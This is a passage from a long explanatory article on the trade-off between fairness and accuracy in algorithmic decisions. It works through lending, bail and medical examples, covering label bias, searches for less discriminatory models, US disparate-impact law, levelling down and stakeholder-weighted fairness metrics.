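| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.25 | 71.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.563 and 0.438 | 0.125 | 70.9% |
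| 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 70.0% |

Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and closing the second half lowers it by another 0.9. The first half has a smaller effect because the first decisions to change are about applicants with a *p* close to 1/2, for whom the lender's original decisions were little better than chance. Passing the four-fifths test requires thresholds of about 0.56 and 0.44, which lower accuracy by 0.4 points.

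Menon and Williamson proved that the curve generally has this shape when the metric is a difference between selection rates. As the fairness requirement gets stricter, the best achievable accuracy never rises, and each further step lowers it by at least as much as the last. They also showed that the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy until it exceeds the level of fairness that the most accurate model already reaches. Beyond that level, the loss depends on how closely the outcome and the protected attribute are linked. If the features that predict repayment are poor predictors of an applicant's group, even a strict fairness requirement reduces accuracy by almost nothing.

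Group size matters too. If group B made up only 20 percent of the applicants, closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy would require thresholds of 0.54 for group A and 0.34 for group B. The minority's threshold moves further because one extra approval raises a small group's selection rate more than a large one's. The total loss shrinks to 0.8 points of accuracy, but the lender would be approving people in group B who have about a one in three chance of repaying, and most of them would end up with a default on their record.

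### Why the best model cannot gain accuracy

The rule that approves everyone whose *p* is above 1/2 is the most accurate possible rule. A fairness constraint excludes some rules, and the best remaining rule cannot be more accurate than the best overall. If the constraint changes the decision about anyone whose *p* is not exactly 1/2, expected accuracy falls. Kearns called this a tautology in an interview with Daniel Akst for the *Pennsylvania Gazette*.

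It is a tautology only under four assumptions. One is that the recorded outcomes are correct. If they aren't, the "most accurate" rule may be the one that best reproduces past bias. Another is that the lender knows the true probabilities. Real lenders only have estimates, so their models fall inside the curve and can become both fairer and more accurate.

The features must stay the same as well, as an example from Kearns's own talk shows. In it, a college predicts success from school grades and scores on the SAT, a US admissions test. Applicants from a minority group are slightly better qualified than the rest but have lower SAT scores, because they cannot afford coaching and repeat attempts. A single dividing line between acceptance and rejection fits the majority but rejects every qualified minority applicant, and making that line fairer reduces accuracy. If the college may use each applicant's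 group as a feature, it can draw a separate line for each group, and the result is both fairer and more accurate.

The last assumption is a fixed population. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studied what happens without it. In the paper's model, borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, and the same people later apply again. A policy on the frontier at launch can then turn out worse than a fairer one for both the lender and the applicants. If fairness means doing as well as possible by the worse-off group, this happens when members approved at the lender's break-even point go on to cost the lender less than they would have if rejected. In tests on FICO credit score data, which counted losses only on loans the lender had made, the policies that gave fairness a small weight turned out worse than fairer ones for both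 sides.

However, Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender that measures its success by accuracy can gain when applicants become less creditworthy, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify. A fairer policy that improves accuracy over time therefore may not have helped anyone.

The proof is sound for an ideal classifier at one moment, but a developer can't use it to determine whether an ordinary model would lose accuracy if its gap were smaller.

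### The price in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the cost in a case where errors matter a great deal. They took 3,377 black and white defendants from the COMPAS data and trained a new model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then compared several ways of detaining 30 percent of defendants before trial. The safest was a single risk threshold for everyone. They measured each fairness requirement against it:

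| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of convictions | 4% | 10% |

The number of detainees was fixed, so detaining a low-risk person meant releasing a higher-risk one. But the single threshold detained a larger share of black defendants (40 percent) than of white ones (18 percent). Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white ones.

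These figures support the case for measuring the trade-off because they give a legislature something definite to weigh on each side. But they are estimates, and they are based on arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could distort arrest data, but think the problem is smaller for violent offences than for minor ones.

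They also point out that the tension would usually remain even if both groups had the same base rate. If one group has more people at the high-risk end, more of its members will be detained under a single threshold, even if the two groups have the same average risk. The conflict between demographic parity and public safety therefore arises in more cases than the impossibility theorems alone would suggest.

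They wrote that it is unclear what is best in any given situation, and they did not recommend one point on the curve. They suggested changing the situation through better data, a higher threshold that detains fewer people from every group, or community supervision instead of jail. Such measures can ease the whole trade-off, but someone who looks only at the existing curve will miss them.

### A frontier that does not depend on the algorithm

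The results so far cover particular metrics, but Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a more general result for yes-or-no decisions. They give each of the four possible outcomes one value for the decision-maker and one for the person affected. The fairness score depends on the average benefit to each group. It could be the difference between the groups' averages or, for someone who cares most about the worst-off, the average for the group that benefits least.

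They prove that every rule on the Pareto frontier applies a threshold to the probability of the outcome, with a separate threshold for each group. Under any other rule, the decision-maker can always gain by shifting decisions between people in one group who have different probabilities, without changing that group's average benefit. Such a rule therefore cannot be on the frontier.

The position of the frontier depends on the population, the values attached to the outcomes and the fairness score, not on the type of model or whether mitigation happens before, during or after training. An auditor could therefore also compare a lender's actual model with the frontier to see whether there is room for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that does the same job about as well with a smaller group gap. Wilms and Heitz show that the auditor would only need to know how the probabilities are distributed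 within each group. These distributions must still be estimated from data, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) is one attempt to do so.

The theorem handles one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds, which needs two. It also has the unpleasant consequence that, for some fairness scores, the frontier includes rules that select people with lower probabilities of success over people with higher ones.

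Wilms and Heitz's example fits a treatment that saves people who have a disease but has severe side effects for people who don't. A patient gains 1 if the treatment was needed and loses 1 if it was not. The decision-maker, say a hospital, gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one. With no fairness requirement, the hospital should treat everyone whose probability of disease is above one in three. But in their simulated population, the best way to get the gap in average benefit between groups below 0.18 was to treat the patients *least* likely to be ill in one group and turn away those most likely to be.

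Suppose the hospital wants to reduce the average benefit in the better-off group. If it turns away a patient with a 90 percent probability of disease, it loses 0.85 and the group's total benefit falls by 0.80. If it turns away a patient with a 60 percent probability, it loses 0.40 but the group's total benefit falls by only 0.20. For each unit of benefit removed, the hospital therefore loses about half as much by rejecting the patient who is more likely to have the disease.

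This can happen when the same decision helps some people and harms others, but not with demographic parity, where the score counts every approval as equally good for the person. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found that predictive parity can also lead to unfairness within a group if the groups' performance levels differ greatly.

The hospital's rule is an especially harmful form of levelling down, but a plot of fairness against performance would show it as an efficient compromise. Anyone choosing from a frontier therefore needs to see who gets what under each rule, as well as the two scores.

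### Choosing in the open

Choosing a point on the curve is uncomfortable, but the main argument for drawing it is that the choice happens anyway. Every model in use has some level of accuracy and some gap between groups, whether or not anyone has measured them. Kearns told Akst that people who refuse to look at the trade-off may end up with both lower accuracy and a larger gap than if they had faced it.

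For example, if the second invented lender never considers fairness, it ends up in the first row of the table, approving 62.5 percent of group A and 37.5 percent of group B. In effect, it has given the gap no weight. Halving the gap would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and many managers would probably have accepted that if they had seen the figure.

In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, Kearns and Roth take differential privacy as their model for approaching fairness. Its mathematics gives people a precise language for debating how much privacy they should have, but does not settle the question, which Kearns and Roth call "a policy decision that has no universal answer". They hope for something similar in fairness, but expect it to be messier because reasonable definitions of fairness conflict with one another.

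Because λ affects only the thresholds, an organisation can also change the trade-off without training a new model. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, imagine a company whose regulator tightens its guidelines a few months after launch, when retraining a large model would be too expensive. They note that adjusting thresholds afterwards often gives a worse compromise than building fairness into the training. Their method trains the model so that later adjustments reduce accuracy less, and in their experiments it was competitive with methods that retrain the model for every new setting.

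The weak point of this view is the word "responsible". Kearns would like political leaders, philosophers and others in society to make these judgements, but drawing a trade-off curve doesn't require their involvement. A lender can draw one and leave the choice to the same staff who built the model.

### Where the law forbids group thresholds

With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, the lender declines someone in group A with a 55 percent chance of repaying and approves someone in group B with a 45 percent chance, solely because of their groups. In many settings the law forbids using a protected attribute this way, so the best points on the curve may be illegal.

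Corbett-Davies and colleagues took this objection seriously. They expected race-specific bail thresholds to trigger strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They saw this as a point in favour of the single threshold. So a person can support measuring what is lost by making a system fairer and still decide, on legal or moral grounds, not to accept that loss.

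One way round the problem is to infer group membership from other data. Menon and Williamson showed that when the protected attribute is not an input, the best rule gives each person their own threshold, which depends on how likely they are to belong to each group. Write *q* for the probability that an applicant belongs to group A, given everything else the lender knows. With two equal groups, the derivation above gives a threshold of

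1/2 + λ × (2*q* − 1)

At λ = 0.1, an applicant with *q* = 0.9 needs a 58 percent chance of repaying, and one with *q* = 0.1 needs 42 percent. This rule can never be more accurate than open group thresholds at the same gap, because it uses less information. It also wrongly penalises members of group B whose data look typical of group A. They face a threshold of 58 percent, which is higher than if the lender had ignored fairness.

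Ordinary training can produce something similar without anyone intending it. Using US census data on incomes, Wilms and Heitz tested an existing method that searches for fair and accurate models. When the method reduced the selection gap to 0.05, its decisions closely resembled those made with separate thresholds for the two groups. It had no access to the protected attribute when making decisions, but other features carried enough information about group membership. Wilms and Heitz call this single experiment anecdotal, but its result follows naturally from the theorem. They ask whether courts that regard explicit group thresholds as discriminatory should treat such a model the same way, and what would then remain of the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

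Kearns mentioned changing the law as one possible fix. In the college example, a ban on using an applicant's group would force the college to apply one cutoff to everyone, which shuts out the people the ban is supposed to protect. That is a good argument to make to a legislature, but a developer has to comply with current law, so the curve it shows managers should include only models it could lawfully use. It could also calculate a second curve with separate cutoffs for each group, purely for comparison. The distance between the curves would estimate how much the ban worsens the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

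## The view that much of the price comes from bad labels and incomplete search

Some researchers argue that fairness often seems to reduce accuracy more than it really does, because the recorded outcomes are unreliable or because developers have tried too few models. If they are right, a developer should check the records and look for better models before giving up any accuracy.

### When the records are wrong

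Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Suppose an employer trains a model on past appraisals of 100 workers in each of two groups, A and B, and 50 workers in each group are good at the job. Managers judge group A correctly, but in group B they mark down 20 good part-time workers. The records therefore show 50 good workers in group A and only 30 in group B.

Two models each pick 50 people from group A, 40 of whom are good. Model 1 fits the appraisals closely, so it learns to avoid part-timers in group B. It picks 30 people from that group, 26 of them good, and 24 of those 26 have good appraisals. Model 2 picks 50 people from group B, 40 of them good, and again 24 have good appraisals.

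| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio, B to A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the appraisals | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy on true performance | 76% | 80% |
| TPR gap on the appraisals | 0 | 0 |
| TPR gap on true performance | 0.28 | 0 |

Closing the selection gap raises accuracy by four points, but an employer with only the appraisals would conclude that it lowers accuracy by ten. The appraisals also distort the fairness metric. Model 1 misses almost half of the good workers in group B, yet it appears to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly when measured against the appraisals.

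In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) produced this reversal in an experiment. They took the COMPAS data, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, removed cases until both groups had the same base rate, and then corrupted some of the labels. The fairer models looked less accurate when scored on the corrupted labels but were more accurate on the original ones, where their lead grew with the amount of corruption.

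This assumes that the true outcome is unrelated to group membership. When Wick and colleagues kept the original COMPAS base rates, which differ by group, pushing the groups towards equal selection rates at first reduced accuracy, even when measured against the original labels. It improved accuracy only after they had corrupted enough of those labels.

*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also tested selection bias, by making positive cases from the protected group less likely to enter the training data. Two standard fairness methods then overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. The paper's own method did better by enforcing equal selection rates on a large set of unlabelled data (people with no recorded outcomes). A reviewer objected, in comments on the paper's NeurIPS page, that this assumes the unlabelled data are fair.

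Reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight than others, was one of the methods that overcorrected. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and instead found that reweighing dealt with selection bias but not label bias. A developer who suspects that the records are biased therefore needs to know which kind of bias they contain before choosing a remedy.

### Finding the better rule from biased records

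Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an equal opportunity constraint can sometimes help a developer who has only the biased records find the better model. They assume that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η (eta), in each. They also assume that each positive label in group B is then flipped to negative with probability ν (nu).

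Take η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5. Among the people in group B whom the best rule would select, 80 percent are truly positive but only 40 percent still have a positive label. A model that simply minimises errors on these records will reject everyone in group B. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that selects nobody in group B must also select nobody in group A, where 80 percent of the corresponding people have positive labels. If group B makes up a share *r* of the population, the best rule beats rejecting everyone when

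(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The first term is the surplus of positive over negative labels among those the best rule would select in group A, and the second is the same surplus for group B. With *r* = 0.25, the terms are 0.45 and −0.05. Their sum is positive, so the constraint recovers the best rule. Equalised odds would not work here, because the flipped positives in group B count as false positives and make the best rule appear to violate it.

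This would not help the employer, whose managers marked down part-timers rather than marking down good workers at random. Blum and Stangl also assume equal base rates, unlimited data and a disadvantaged group that is not too large. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of bias, provided that the most accurate model on the clean data is itself fair.

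The obvious objection is that hardly anyone has the true labels. The employer would have the same appraisals if group B really contained only 30 good workers, and Model 2 would then be ten points less accurate. Calculations on the appraisals alone can't distinguish these two situations, but outside evidence might. For example, other managers could re-grade a sample of work without knowing who did it. Blum and Stangl point to research on offences that different groups commit at similar rates, though police arrest the groups at very different rates. Without such evidence, label bias is a reason to distrust a trade-off curve, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is false.

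### When the features are poor

Even when labels are correct, the features can describe one group less well. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, use an exam as their example. Half of each group is qualified, and within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people each have a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, but unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in the disadvantaged group.

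The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. At these marks, 2.3 percent of qualified people in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7 percent in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's mark to 2 equalises these rates but reduces accuracy in that group from 93.3 to 90.9 percent.

Dutta and colleagues proved that there is always some ideal version of the data on which the fair rule is also the most accurate. Here, that would be a version in which unqualified people in both groups score 0 on average. But there can be many such versions, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any of them matches reality, so it is weak evidence about any actual exam.

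More usefully, they show that a new feature makes qualified and unqualified people easier to tell apart if and only if it contains information about the outcome that the existing features lack. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. Accuracy under equal opportunity then rises from 90.9 to 92.7 percent.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in US property tax. Counties tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. The researchers built two valuation models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three property features and the other using every available feature. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

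Fairness here means how evenly the tax falls on cheap and expensive homes, rather than a gap between groups. The simpler models left plenty of room for improvement. A tougher test added census data to the counties' own valuations. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229. But more accuracy does not always mean more fairness. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, and their successful appeals correct real errors but shift the tax burden towards everyone else.

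### Equally accurate models with different gaps

With the same data, a developer can usually train many models with nearly equal accuracy that make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It matters for fairness because these models can also have different gaps between groups.

The first invented lender made 22 errors in group B, declining 16 people who would have repaid and approving 6 who would have defaulted. A model with 11 errors of each kind would be equally accurate but would approve 40 people in group B instead of 30. The selection ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, but precision in group B would fall from 0.80 to 0.73. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would therefore earn less with the second model.

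*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model with equal accuracy and a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. Developers already try many features, settings and ways of filling in missing data to find the most accurate model, and comparing group gaps at the same time adds little work. Changing what the model predicts can also help. Researchers working on US tax audits, for example, predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud, which reduced the disparity without any new data.

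Black and colleagues concede that a large reduction is not guaranteed. A model that makes few errors has few to redistribute, and nobody knows beforehand which change will help most.

### Where the legal duty comes from

The search for a less discriminatory alternative comes from US law on disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral on paper but exclude one group more than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that employers may use such practices only if business necessity justifies them. In *Albemarle v. Moody* (1975), it added that workers could still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's interests with less racial effect. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

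The plaintiff first shows a disparity, the employer then justifies the practice, and the plaintiff can then defeat that justification with an alternative practice. Courts disagree about whether the alternative must work equally well or only comparably well, and about how much extra cost an employer must accept.

Black and colleagues want the employer or lender to do the search, because it has the data and the staff. They found some support for this in older law. One appeals court held in the 1970s that employers had to show there was no acceptable alternative. Under the federal guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths ratio, an employer should also make a reasonable search for alternatives when it validates a selection test.

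Those guidelines are now weak support because the Justice Department has issued a legal opinion against them and the EEOC has proposed withdrawing them. Executive Order 14281 had already directed federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Neither the order nor the legal opinion repeals the 1991 statute, so workers can still bring their own cases under Title VII.

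Lenders are in a different position, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. A regulation extended the doctrine to credit, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from that regulation. A lender needs to check which version is in force, and state anti-discrimination laws may also apply. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap is worth searching for whether or not the law requires it.

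### What a search finds

The developer starts the search by deciding how much performance loss is negligible, then trains many variants, discards those that lose more than this, and picks the one with the smallest group gap on data not used in training. Black and colleagues would also require the firm to record why it stopped searching.

The margin within which two models count as performing equally well can decide whether a fairer one is adopted, as it did at Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for black applicants than for white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of the model's features and different settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. Their performance fell within the range of uncertainty around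 Upstart's own performance measure, so the monitor considered them equivalent. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The process took almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, turns the search into an optimisation problem for linear models. Their software finds the linear model with the smallest disparity among those that meet the firm's requirements, or establishes that none meets them. The answer is definite, but only for linear models and the data at hand.

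Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a much cruder search. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data, chose the version with the smallest selection gap on a second dataset, and measured it on a third. They scored performance as the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. These are the changes relative to the average retrained model on US census incomes:

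| Type of model | Change in selection gap | Change in performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −0.045 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | −0.017 | −0.019 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | −0.010 | +0.012 |

The gap shrank for every type of model, and the random forest's performance also improved. On German credit records, a much smaller dataset with a small initial gap, no reduction was significant. The version that looked fairest there was the fairest on the third dataset only about 1 percent of the time, the rate expected from picking one of 100 versions at random.

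Chance is a serious problem because the smallest of 100 measured gaps will usually be partly luck. A firm could also deliberately choose a model whose gap only looks small, a practice researchers call D-hacking. A final test on fresh data, like the third dataset here, guards against both. A firm that searches honestly will still sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues doubt that punishing firms for this is wise.

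In court there may be no fresh data left to test an alternative on. Laufer and colleagues point out that a plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old data and every applicant in the new data. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap on the second, but it is useless. A court also can't easily check accuracy on the new data, because repayment takes years to observe and declined applicants never get the chance to repay. Their definition therefore requires a reasonable projection that the alternative will be at least as accurate in future and have a significantly smaller gap. Judges would find that projection technically difficult to assess, and measured results alone can't settle it.

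### When the search reaches its limit

Could a firm argue that no fairer model was possible? Laufer and colleagues calculated when that defence works. With *w* as the weight on false positives in their performance score, a rule with no selection gap can match the firm's model whenever the model scores no more than

1 − min(*n*₁ / *n*₊, *w* × *n*₂ / *n*₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rate, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default. For the first invented lender, with *w* = 1, the limit is 1 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.80, and its model scores 0.74 − 0.16 = 0.58. The accuracy limit is 90 percent and the model reaches 79 percent, so the difference in base rates does not make a gap unavoidable for this lender.

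This test is lenient, however, because the matching rule may use the true outcomes, which no lender knows in advance. It shows that a gap isn't mathematically inevitable, but not that a model using the available features could close it.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Getting arbitrarily close to that model is feasible, at least for a firm that knows the full distribution of applicants. Real firms have only samples, so they need a rule for when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a way to estimate the most a firm could still gain by training more models, so the firm could stop when that figure is too small to matter.

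A trade-off that remains after a thorough search may be real. Poe and El Mestari (2023) think the trade-off between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes for groups is an external constraint, and they accuse much of the field of fallacious reasoning for treating it as subjective. Wilms and Heitz's theorem supports them when the population and set of features are fixed, because no choice of algorithm can then move the frontier.

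## The view that no metric can decide what is fair

People in the third camp accept that toolkits measure gaps between groups correctly, but they doubt that a gap shows whether anyone has suffered an injustice, or that closing it would put the injustice right. In their view, a developer can correct the labels, search thoroughly for better models and draw an accurate trade-off frontier without establishing whether the system is fair.

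### What lies outside the model

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, and that calling the software inside them fair is a category error. Computer scientists learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This habit, called abstraction, makes software reusable, but here it leaves out the people who act on the model's output.

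Their main example is the risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 percent of defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow the recommendation in 60 percent of these cases in group A and 90 percent in group B, and they detain nobody else. The judges therefore detain 18 percent of group A and 27 percent of group B, although the tool satisfies demographic parity exactly. A developer could catch this by running the same metric on the judges' decisions, so this part of the critique is an argument for better measurement. Selbst and colleagues recommend that developers include at least one social element, such as the judge, in what they model and test.

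Their other objections are harder to meet. Fairness depends partly on procedure. An employer who fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. People also disagree about what fairness means, and legislatures and courts change their answers. Developers who write one definition into code take a side in that disagreement, often without a transparent process. Risk scores can also change a court's priorities. Punishment has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only how dangerous someone is, and judges may come to give that more weight because it has a number attached. Finally, it may be best not to use a tool at all, an option that plots comparing models don't show.

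In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue that researchers who set fairness against accuracy are making a choice, one that assumes mathematical equality can stand in for fairness and that both quantities can be measured without considering history. In a district where banks refused to lend for decades, for example, residents might now have less wealth and default more often. Even if every record were correct, so that there was no label bias, the trade-off curve would present equal approval rates as a loss of accuracy without showing who caused the difference in defaults. Cooper and Abrams want researchers to state their moral assumptions first, and suggest reconsidering whether to frame the problem as a trade-off at all.

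Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that a narrow focus on isolated decisions leads to both the impossibility results and models that deepen oppression while appearing fair. He proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which uses legal and philosophical theories of substantive equality to evaluate whether an algorithm promotes justice in practice. The impossibility results remain mathematically true under this approach, but they can matter less. For example, if a high-risk label led to supervision and support instead of jail, false positive rates could still differ between groups, but a false positive would do much less harm.

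### One standard, unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make a different criticism of group metrics in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They point out that the threshold and the distribution of risk in each group determine the error rates. If the distributions differ, one threshold for everyone will usually produce different error rates.

For example, the second invented lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B.

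| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| False positive rate | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every metric shows a gap between the groups, yet two applicants with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision. The lender's standard is visible only among applicants whose chance of repaying is close to 0.5, whereas error rates also average over applicants far from that threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. To equalise the true positive rates without changing group A's threshold, the lender would have to lower group B's to about 0.37, which is a double standard. Comparing error rates therefore doesn't prove whether a lender holds groups to the same standard.

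This helps the third camp's case against metrics but also divides the camp, because its members can reject the same metric and recommend opposite policies. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the most common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern decisions at the margin, which favours a single threshold. Someone who follows Green would ask why group B's chances of repaying are lower and whether the lender should take them as given.

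### When a gap closes because care gets worse

Levelling down is the clearest case of a metric improving while people's lives don't. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than white ones. Suppose that 100 people in each group will develop cancer:

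| | Cases found, white patients | Cases found, black patients | Gap | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90 | 70 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Flag more black patients | 90 | 80 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Also flag fewer white patients | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The first change finds ten more cancers but also leads to extra scans for healthy people. Suppose the hospital decides that it can't accept any more false alarms. It can still close the rest of the gap by missing ten more cancers among white patients, which helps no black patient. The system then misses as many cancers in total as it did at the start.

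Equal opportunity permits this because it requires the two rates to be equal but does not set their level. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets this requirement. As with the second lender's thresholds, this changes uncertain decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern with standard tools. They modified the code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide to allow deeper decision trees, so that the model could tell the groups apart, and ran it on US census data with three different fairness constraints. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. An example from AIF360 behaved the same way. They attribute this to the demand for strict equality rather than to a bug in either toolkit. They would keep gap metrics, which they consider a useful warning when developers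 use them only for diagnosis.

Sometimes the better-off group has to lose something. If a firm has ten jobs, giving one more to women means giving one fewer to men. But unless scans are scarce, finding a white patient's cancer doesn't stop a hospital from finding a black patient's.

The moral meaning of levelling down can also depend on facts that rates don't capture. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Access fell to zero for everyone in both places, so any gap metric would give the same result, even though Jackson's decision showed contempt and Benton County's showed solidarity.

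Two kinds of rule avoid rewarding the third row of the table. Minimax fairness chooses the model whose worst group error is smallest:

minimise, over all models, the largest error rate of any group

Minimax resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the worst-off. In the example, the worst group's miss rate is 30 percent in the first row and 20 percent in the other two. The last two rows are therefore better under minimax, but choosing between them requires a tie-breaker, such as the fewest missed cases overall.

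Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum-rate constraint, such as requiring the system to find at least 80 percent of cancers in every group. Lowering the rate for white patients below 90 percent then brings no gain in fairness. In their census experiment, raising the minimum selection rate increased women's rate until it matched men's, after which both rose together. This usually reduced accuracy more than an ordinary parity constraint with the same gap, because it required changing decisions in which the model had more confidence. They plotted these results on training data to avoid noise, so the accuracy figures may not hold for new people.

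Both rules are also metrics, so a developer could accept the levelling-down argument against using gaps as targets and still keep optimising a metric. Someone still has to choose the floor, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think mathematical convenience should not settle that choice.

### Equal decisions and unequal effects

All of these rules count decisions and errors. What matters to a patient is the effect, which can differ between people who receive the same decision. Suppose a treatment has these benefits, on an invented scale:

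| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | +8 | −3 |
| Not treated | −6 | 0 |

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. In each group, the hospital treats 40 of the 50 sick patients and mistakenly treats 10 of the 50 healthy ones. Every metric based on the confusion matrix then shows a gap of zero between the groups. But suppose patients in group B live far from the hospital and miss their follow-up care, so successful treatment is worth 4 to them instead of 8. The average benefit is then 2.3 in group A and 0.7 in group B.

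A better model alone can't close this gap. Even if it made no mistakes in group B, the average there would be 50 × 4 / 100 = 2.0, still below group A. Keeping the old model and arranging follow-up care for group B would raise its average to 2.3. With other numbers, the better model could help more than follow-up care, but a developer who looks only at the confusion matrix would never compare the two.

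The numbers in a benefit table are moral judgements. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, assume that a loan is worth +10 to a borrower who repays and −5 to one who defaults, and that a refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid. On that scale, the first invented lender's 20 extra loans helped group B, because the eight borrowers who repaid gained 88 and the twelve who defaulted lost 60. If a default were worth −8 instead of −5, the same loans would have done slightly more harm than good.

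### Letting the people affected choose

One constructive reply is that the people affected should choose the metrics and the weights. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, offer eight metrics for this, all expressed as ratios where 1 means parity. They come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or group averages, whether to adjust for merit or treat existing differences as unjust, and whether to count everyone or only people who truly have the outcome. Training then minimises

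prediction error − λ × (weighted sum of the eight ratios)

where stakeholders set the weights and λ controls how much fairness counts overall.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on four datasets and worked through two cases. In the COMPAS case, "public safety advocates" want black and white reoffenders with similar records of past offences to get similar predictions. "Civil rights organisations" want similar average predictions for whole groups. These are three possible compromises:

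| Weights, safety and civil rights | Ratio for matched individuals | Ratio for groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
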